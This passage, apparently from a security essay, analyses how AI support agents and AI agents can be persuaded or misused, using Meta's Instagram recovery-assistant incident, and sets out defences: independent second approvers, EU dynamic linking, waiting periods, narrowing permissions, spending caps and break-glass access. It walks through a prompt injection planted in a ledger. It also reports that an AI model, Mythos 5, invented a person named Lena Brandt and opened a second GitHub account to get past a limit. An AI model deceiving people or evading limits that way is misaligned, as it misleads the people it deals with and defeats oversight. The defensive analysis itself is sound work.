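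Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in a separate code path, which did not check whether the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account. Others described the incident as a kind of persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* says the assistant treated whoever was talking to it as the account's owner.

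The blanking test, which removes everything from one of these conversations except the account name and the new email address, helps to separate the two explanations. If Meta's explanation is right, the reset would still have gone to the attacker, because nothing compared the address with the account's records, so the attacker did not need to persuade the assistant. If the assistant decided for itself whether to believe the requester, it might have refused when the requester's other words were removed.

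Most of the public evidence suggests that a check was missing. The reported request involved no elaborate story, and strangers could copy it from a video. To fix the problem, Meta plans to have software compare the address supplied with the address on file, which would make sense only if that comparison had been missing or broken. Goldin's comments also appeared four days before Meta gave its explanation.

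Meta's explanation is open to some doubt because only Meta has seen the code, and it has a commercial interest in defending its assistant. Press reports also describe the assistant linking the new address to the account, which is a larger role than Meta's letter gives it. Even on Meta's version, "functioned as intended" is a generous description of a recovery service that gave accounts to strangers for six weeks. The assistant may have done its own part correctly, but that part was safe only if some other software checked the address.

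The difference between the two readings matters for the claim that persuasion cannot defeat an infrastructure-level control. If the check was missing, there was no working control to talk past. In that case, the first premise failed because the system acted on an address that the requester had supplied, and the attacks show that complete mediation has to cover every code path. They also support the engineers' advice, since comparing two email addresses would have stopped them, while training the assistant to be more suspicious would have done little.

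If the assistant was persuaded, Meta had let a language model decide who could get into an account, with little to go on besides the requester's text. The engineers' claim could still be true of Meta's other software, but that would not have helped the people who lost their accounts. A stricter assistant might then have refused more impostors, but also more honest users. On present evidence, the first reading, in which the assistant was not persuaded, is more likely, so the incident is weak evidence that AI support agents are easy to persuade.

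A second factor protected accounts under either reading. Meta says intruders could log in only where the owner had not turned one on, and the attackers said their method failed against accounts that had one. Even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. In the calls that the FBI and CISA describe, a second factor gave much less protection because the support desk could reset it. The protection therefore depends on whether the channel that restores the password can also remove the second factor.

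Human agents do not always verify who is asking, although The Next Web argues that one would have done so before adding an email address. Scattered Spider has persuaded many people to reset logins, and Clorox alleges that its help desk did so without verifying the requester. People and software differ more clearly in how their failures spread. A criminal who gets past one desk worker has to start again with the next, who may be more careful, but anyone who hears about a software flaw can use it. Meta's upper figure comes to roughly 450 accounts a day. But Meta could close the route in a day by switching off one tool, whereas a company with a careless help desk has to change the habits of everyone who answers the phone.

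### What an agent would need

Nobody has reported an AI agent making any of these requests on its own behalf. The attackers were people, so applying the lesson to an agent requires several assumptions.

The agent must first be able to reach the support channel. A refund agent whose only connection is to the payment system can't phone anyone, so how persuasive it is doesn't matter. But many agents can send email or post in a company's chat, and some can open accounts on public websites, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to get its code into myNetwork. A network rule can remove this access without anyone judging what the agent writes.

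The agent also needs a plausible identity, which makes a help desk a harder target than an open source project. Mythos 5 could invent Lena Brandt because anyone may comment on a public project. A help desk has no account to restore for an invented person, so the agent would have to pose as a real one. An agent that manages an employee's mailbox and calendar would be well placed to do this, because it could already have the facts that Scattered Spider has to collect from outside, and messages it sent from the employee's account would carry the employee's name.

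An AI agent might not need to lie to get past a support desk. Suppose it tells the desk, truthfully as far as it knows, that an employee can't log in and needs a new password sent to a different address. If a prompt injection made the agent request that address, questioning the agent would not expose the problem, but calling the employee on a number already on file would.

Third, the agent needs a voice or writing style that the desk accepts. Current models can easily manage this in a text chat. On the phone, the AI callers in Dolan's report could hold a conversation, but none of them had to pass as a particular person. Imitating an employee's voice is less necessary at a contracted desk, where the worker may never have heard it. Voice doesn't matter with an automated assistant like Meta's.

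Even an agent that met all three conditions would need a way to receive the new login. It can read a reset link sent to a mailbox it manages, but if a code goes to the employee's phone, the agent has to persuade a second person, the employee, to read it out.

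## Arrangements that leave less to persuasion

Any rule that two people must approve an action adds little protection if the second person approves because the first already has. Suppose an agent needs a help desk to reset a login and an employee to read out a code. If the employee reads out the code because the help desk has already agreed to the reset, the agent has little more persuading to do than if it needed only the help desk.

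### What a second approver adds

As an illustration, an approver who wrongly accepts 1% of bad requests has, as before, a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent ones. If a second approver with the same error rate decides independently, a bad request gets through only when both accept it, and the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through falls to about 1%. For *n* requests and an error rate of *p*, the second approver lowers this chance from 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 1 − (1 − *p*²)ⁿ.

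Now suppose the second approver simply follows the first a share *f* of the time and otherwise decides independently. Once the first has wrongly accepted a request, the second accepts it with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. The chance of at least one acceptance is then

1 − (1 − *p*(*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*))ⁿ

| Approvers | Chance that one bad request gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
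|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 63% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two, the second following the first one time in ten | 0.109% | 10% |
| Two, the second following the first half the time | 0.505% | 40% |

Adding more approvers who tend to follow the first one fixes this only slowly. If each later approver separately follows the first approver half the time, the company needs eight approvers to do better than two independent ones.

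Hiding the first approver's decision from the second prevents the second from copying it, but both may still read the same false account. Suppose one bad request in 200 comes with a story that would fool anyone who relied on the agent's summary. Across 100 bad requests, the chance that at least one is approved is then at least 39%, however many approvers rely on the summary.

Limiting attempts can prevent more wrongful acceptances than adding a second approver who tends to agree with the first. With one approver and a limit of three requests, the chance of a wrongful acceptance is about 3%. The limit has to apply to what is requested, such as a refund on a particular order. If it applied to the requester, an agent could start again under another name, as Mythos 5 did when it created a second GitHub account.

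Every extra approver also wrongly refuses some good requests. If two independent approvers each refuse 5% of them, together they refuse almost 10%.

### Two-person rules in practice

In April 2024 Citigroup meant to credit $280 to a customer's account and credited $81 trillion. Fortune (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, says that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said there was "no impact to the bank or our client."

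Citibank made an earlier mistake in August 2020, when it was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, as if Revlon were repaying the loan early. The trial court found that all three people in the approval chain had misunderstood the payment software in the same way. They thought changing one setting would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three.

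Some lenders refused to return about $500 million that Citigroup had wired to them by mistake. They argued that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would err so badly, so the bank's reputation for careful checking made the mistaken payment look more like an intended one. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that the trial judge ruled for the lenders in 2021 and an appeal court reversed the decision in September 2022.

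Nobody tried to deceive the approvers in either case. The cases show that two or three people can approve an absurd payment without any persuasion. They don't show how often second checks work, because a payment that a checker stops rarely becomes news.

The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other, which is stricter than requiring a second signature. A second administrator who doesn't understand the proposed change would not meet that requirement.

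After the September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In a well-known paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. Backups can share a weakness, as the three people at Citibank did. People check less thoroughly when they know others are checking, and they take more risks when they believe a system is safer.

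Norman's example of lax checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that nobody caught the error partly because there were so many reviewers, though one crash can't establish that. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described, but it can't show that they are common in companies.

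The weakness of a two-person rule in software may be that people can waive the second approval, as engineers at AWS did before its December 2025 outage. The rule is an infrastructure-level control only if the software blocks an action until a second person approves it.

### Checking where the requester has no influence

Two people handling the transaction missed the $81 trillion credit before a Citigroup employee noticed it in the account balances. The main advantage of independent verification is that it can expose a mistake or a lie even when the checker is no cleverer than the people who missed it.

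In the shop, the supervisor would check the order system to see whether the parcel arrived, then ask the manager who supposedly promised the refund whether they did. The supervisor should find the manager's number in the staff directory, not in the agent's message. These checks take a few minutes and work only for claims about events that left a record somewhere. The order system can show that a parcel reached the right address, but not whether a customer is telling the truth about finding the box empty.

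European banks automate one such check. Before a transfer, the bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. The final text of new EU payment rules, published by the Council of the EU (2026), extends this check to all credit transfers. The payer can still go ahead after a mismatch, and the bank only has to explain the possible consequences. This helps someone whose landlord uses a different business name, but it also lets a fraudster who has won the payer's trust explain the mismatch away.

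A company could make the same check binding for its agent. If the supplier's name and the account don't match, the payment stops until somebody in accounts calls the supplier on a number from an old contract. This will delay some legitimate payments, especially when a supplier has just changed banks.

### Approving one exact transaction

An approval is easier to misuse when it is vague. A supervisor who tells an agent to "go ahead with the refund" may mean $80 while the agent sends $800. The airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested had a similar gap, because a customer's confirmation of one booking change counted as permission for another.

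EU payment rules deal with this through a requirement called dynamic linking, which *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* sets out. It works as follows:

1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. The payer agrees, and the system generates a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only if the payment it is about to make has the same amount and payee.
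4. If anyone changes either of them, the code becomes invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from alteration. Otherwise, malicious software could show the payer a €50 payment to a bookshop while the code authorised €5,000 to a stranger, and the approval would be tied to a specific payment the payer had never seen.

Both requirements carry over to agents. An approval could cover one file, one recipient and one sending, and include a digital fingerprint of the file that changes if the contents do. Silverlock similarly says that each approval of a high-risk action should name a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. Trusted software, not the agent, should write what the approver reads. This made a large difference to the AI approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested. The drawback is that engineers have to write a reliable description for each type of action,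 and software can describe only the facts it has. It can report that a file contains 4,000 customer records, but perhaps not that the recipient has no good reason to want them.

The best evidence comes from payments. Dynamic linking for online payments is part of strong customer authentication, a wider EU requirement that payers prove their identity in at least two ways. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) report that this requirement has helped reduce fraud, most clearly for cards. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require such checks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic linking, and payments to distant sellers may be riskier for other reasons.

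The effect was less clear for credit transfers, where losses rose 16% in 2024 to €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because scams tricked them into making the payment. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) adds that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value across the EEA. In such a scam, the payer sees the correct amount and payee and approves both. Dynamic linking stops anyone from using that approval for a different payment, but it doesn't protect a payer who has been persuaded to approve the fraudulent one.

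Exact approvals are also awkward when the details are too numerous to read or aren't fixed in advance. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one batch of payments might contain thousands of account numbers. The rules allow a single code for the batch, tied to the total and the list of payees, but nobody is likely to read a list that long. EBA's *Dynamic linking* records a question from the European Banking Federation about purchases whose final price may differ from the amount the payer approved. An agent that books travel or rents computing power will often face the same difficulty. Approving a maximum amount solves it, but lets the agent spend anything up to that maximum.

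### Waiting before a change takes effect

A fraudster who meets a spending limit can try to persuade the victim to raise it. The new EU rules therefore impose a default four-hour delay when customers raise their limits remotely. The bank must notify the customer when someone requests the change and again when the delay ends. According to the Council's text, the delay gives victims time to realise that a fraudster has manipulated them.

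Customers may shorten the delay or opt out of it, but the existing delay applies to that change too. Otherwise, a fraudster could get around the delay with one more request. Once an opt-out takes effect, the customer loses this protection, and the next increase will be immediate.

The same four-hour wait applies when someone remotely activates a banking app on another device, and the bank has to send the alert through more than one channel. A company's help desk could likewise delay activating a new second factor and send an alert to the employee's old phone. An employee who really has lost that phone couldn't work for half a day, so the company might let them skip the wait by coming to the office.

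There are no results yet to judge these delays by. The Council adopted the package by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote on it (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after its official publication.

Four hours may not be enough for a persuaded person to have second thoughts unprompted. In the experiments on AI persuasion, more than a third of an older model's effect on opinions remained after a month. A delay probably helps more by ending the conversation, so that the person can talk to someone else. In a company, the alert should therefore also go to somebody who took no part in the decision, because an alert sent only to the person who made it helps only if that person reconsiders. If an administrator raises the shop's refund cap on Monday and the change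 takes effect on Wednesday, an alert to the head of finance leaves two days to ask why.

The wait should apply only to changes that loosen a control. The EU rule delays increases in a spending limit but not reductions, so a worried customer can lower the limit immediately. A company should likewise let staff reduce an agent's permissions or switch it off without waiting for anyone.

### Permissions that only narrow

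A waiting period still lets somebody agree to loosen a control. In Silverlock's design, permissions can only shrink while a task runs, so nobody can agree to loosen them until the task ends. Certain events reduce the permissions automatically.

Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a company's financial records every night. At the start, the agent may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a result to the finance team. It has ten minutes. When the agent requests the report, the software cuts off the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, and holds the report back until every part of the system has confirmed the change.

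The agent then reads a ledger in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the full account history to the support desk. It tries, but the software blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only in a fixed format of numbers and a status, with no free text. Even if the agent is completely persuaded by the instruction, it no longer has access to the support desk and has nobody to ask for access.

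This is a worked example from a company that sells network security, not a test. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions block harmless actions as well as harmful ones. For example, if the agent finds a real discrepancy that only the processor can explain, it can't ask. Somebody has to authorise a new task, and the software must treat any protected data passed to that task at least as strictly as before.

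An attacker could therefore try to influence the person who authorises the new task. That person at least makes a separate decision, away from the agent's unfinished work. But to avoid complaints later, the people who set the original permissions may make them too broad, and any narrowing then starts from a loose limit.

### Caps that front-line workers cannot lift

The shop can also move some decisions away from the people whom customers and agents can easily reach. Suppose the payment system lets the supervisor approve refunds of up to $500 and no more. A request for $1,200 goes to the finance department, so even a supervisor who fully believes the customer's story can't approve it. The customer also has little reason to keep arguing with a supervisor who can truthfully say that.

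A cap limits the damage when the supervisor is wrong, though it doesn't make the supervisor better at spotting lies. At the illustrative error rate of 1%, 100 bad requests produce one wrongful approval on average. If each request is for $5,000, that approval costs $5,000 without the cap and at most $500 with it. A limit on the running total also protects against repeated requests. If the supervisor can approve no more than $2,000 a day in total, the daily loss can't exceed $2,000 even if the supervisor believes everything.

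EU payment rules place a similar restriction on banks. A bank may not change a customer's spending limit on its own initiative and must refuse any payment above the limit. A caller who persuades a bank employee therefore still cannot get a payment above the limit unless the customer raises it, and the customer has to authenticate to do so remotely. The rule protects customers when bank staff are deceived, but not when customers decide to raise the limit themselves.

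The cap makes customers with large, genuine claims wait for the finance department, which must approve larger refunds. This is an improvement only if finance checks the order itself. If it approves whatever the supervisor forwards with a sympathetic note, the cap adds a delay and very little protection.

### When the rule is wrong

A good argument against making controls this hard to change is that a rule nobody can change stays wrong if it was wrong at the start. If an airline had locked in the faulty cancellation rule that Palumbo and colleagues found, it would have kept turning away customers who were entitled to cancel.

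Heavy checks can also make security worse. To Sagan's three problems, Norman adds a fourth: the most dedicated workers will get around any security measure that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Norman doesn't expect training to solve this, because well-trained and well-motivated people do it too. Silverlock cites Windows, which once asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention to the warnings.

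Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and an extra check on each request takes ten minutes. The company then spends about 167 hours on checks for every bad request it has a chance of stopping. That may be worthwhile for million-dollar transfers, but it makes no sense for $50 refunds, and employees who realize this will look for a way around the check.

These objections rule out making every control permanent and are a good reason to save slow checks for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. But they don't require letting the person under pressure lift a control on the spot. The shop can let finance correct a bad cap within two days without letting the supervisor change it during a call with an angry customer. That still leaves cases in which two days, or even ten minutes, is too long to wait.

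### Emergency access

Suppose a hospital has replaced its "purpose" field with a rule that doctors may open only the files of patients who have an appointment with them. An unconscious patient arrives by ambulance without an appointment, and the doctor needs to know about allergies immediately. Asking an administrator to change the rule would take too long, so hospitals commonly provide emergency access, often called "breaking the glass" after the panel over a fire alarm.

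A doctor who needs emergency access to a patient's file logs in as usual, selects the emergency option and gets that one file for a short time, say an hour. The software records who opened the file, when, and what they looked at, and immediately alerts the hospital's privacy office. The next day, someone other than the doctor compares this access record with the ambulance log and the admissions list. If the patient was never in the emergency department, the doctor has to explain why they opened the file.

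The doctor does not have to persuade anybody beforehand. This is an advantage because an impostor would also claim urgency, and a clerk with 30 seconds to decide could do little but judge how convincing the caller sounded. The software checks only that the person is a doctor on the emergency staff. A reviewer with time and independent records makes the judgement later.

Later review cannot undo the disclosure of a file to someone who should not have read it. Emergency access therefore suits cases where a delay could do more harm than misuse, and where the people who have it can lose their jobs for misusing it. An AI agent has no job to lose, and a prompt injection can make it treat a false emergency as real. A hospital's agent should be able to alert a doctor, but the doctor should be the one to open the file. As the gatekeeper, the doctor should look at the patient and not only at the agent's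 message.

The log needs the same protection as the control. If the person using emergency access can edit the log or turn off the alert, they can hide what they did from the reviewer. The software should write the log to a system that neither the doctor nor the agent can change, and it should record the actions themselves. A typed reason such as "urgent" is worth keeping, but it doesn't prove there was an emergency, because the user can type anything.

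Companies can use a similar arrangement for administrators who lose their logins. They can keep a spare administrator account, split its password in two, and lock each half in a different person's safe. Nobody can get the whole password by phoning one help desk worker, and any use of the account sets off an alert. Afterwards the company changes the password and a third person reviews what the account did. Before opening their safes, the two people should meet the locked-out administrator in person or call a number already on file, since otherwise the same false story could persuade them both.

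Emergency access also has to stay rare. A reviewer can properly investigate 20 uses a month, but 2,000 would bring back the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them. If doctors use emergency access every day for patients transferred from another ward, the hospital should change the ordinary rule to recognise transfers. It can judge whether that change is justified from the transfer records, without relying on the reasons the doctors typed.
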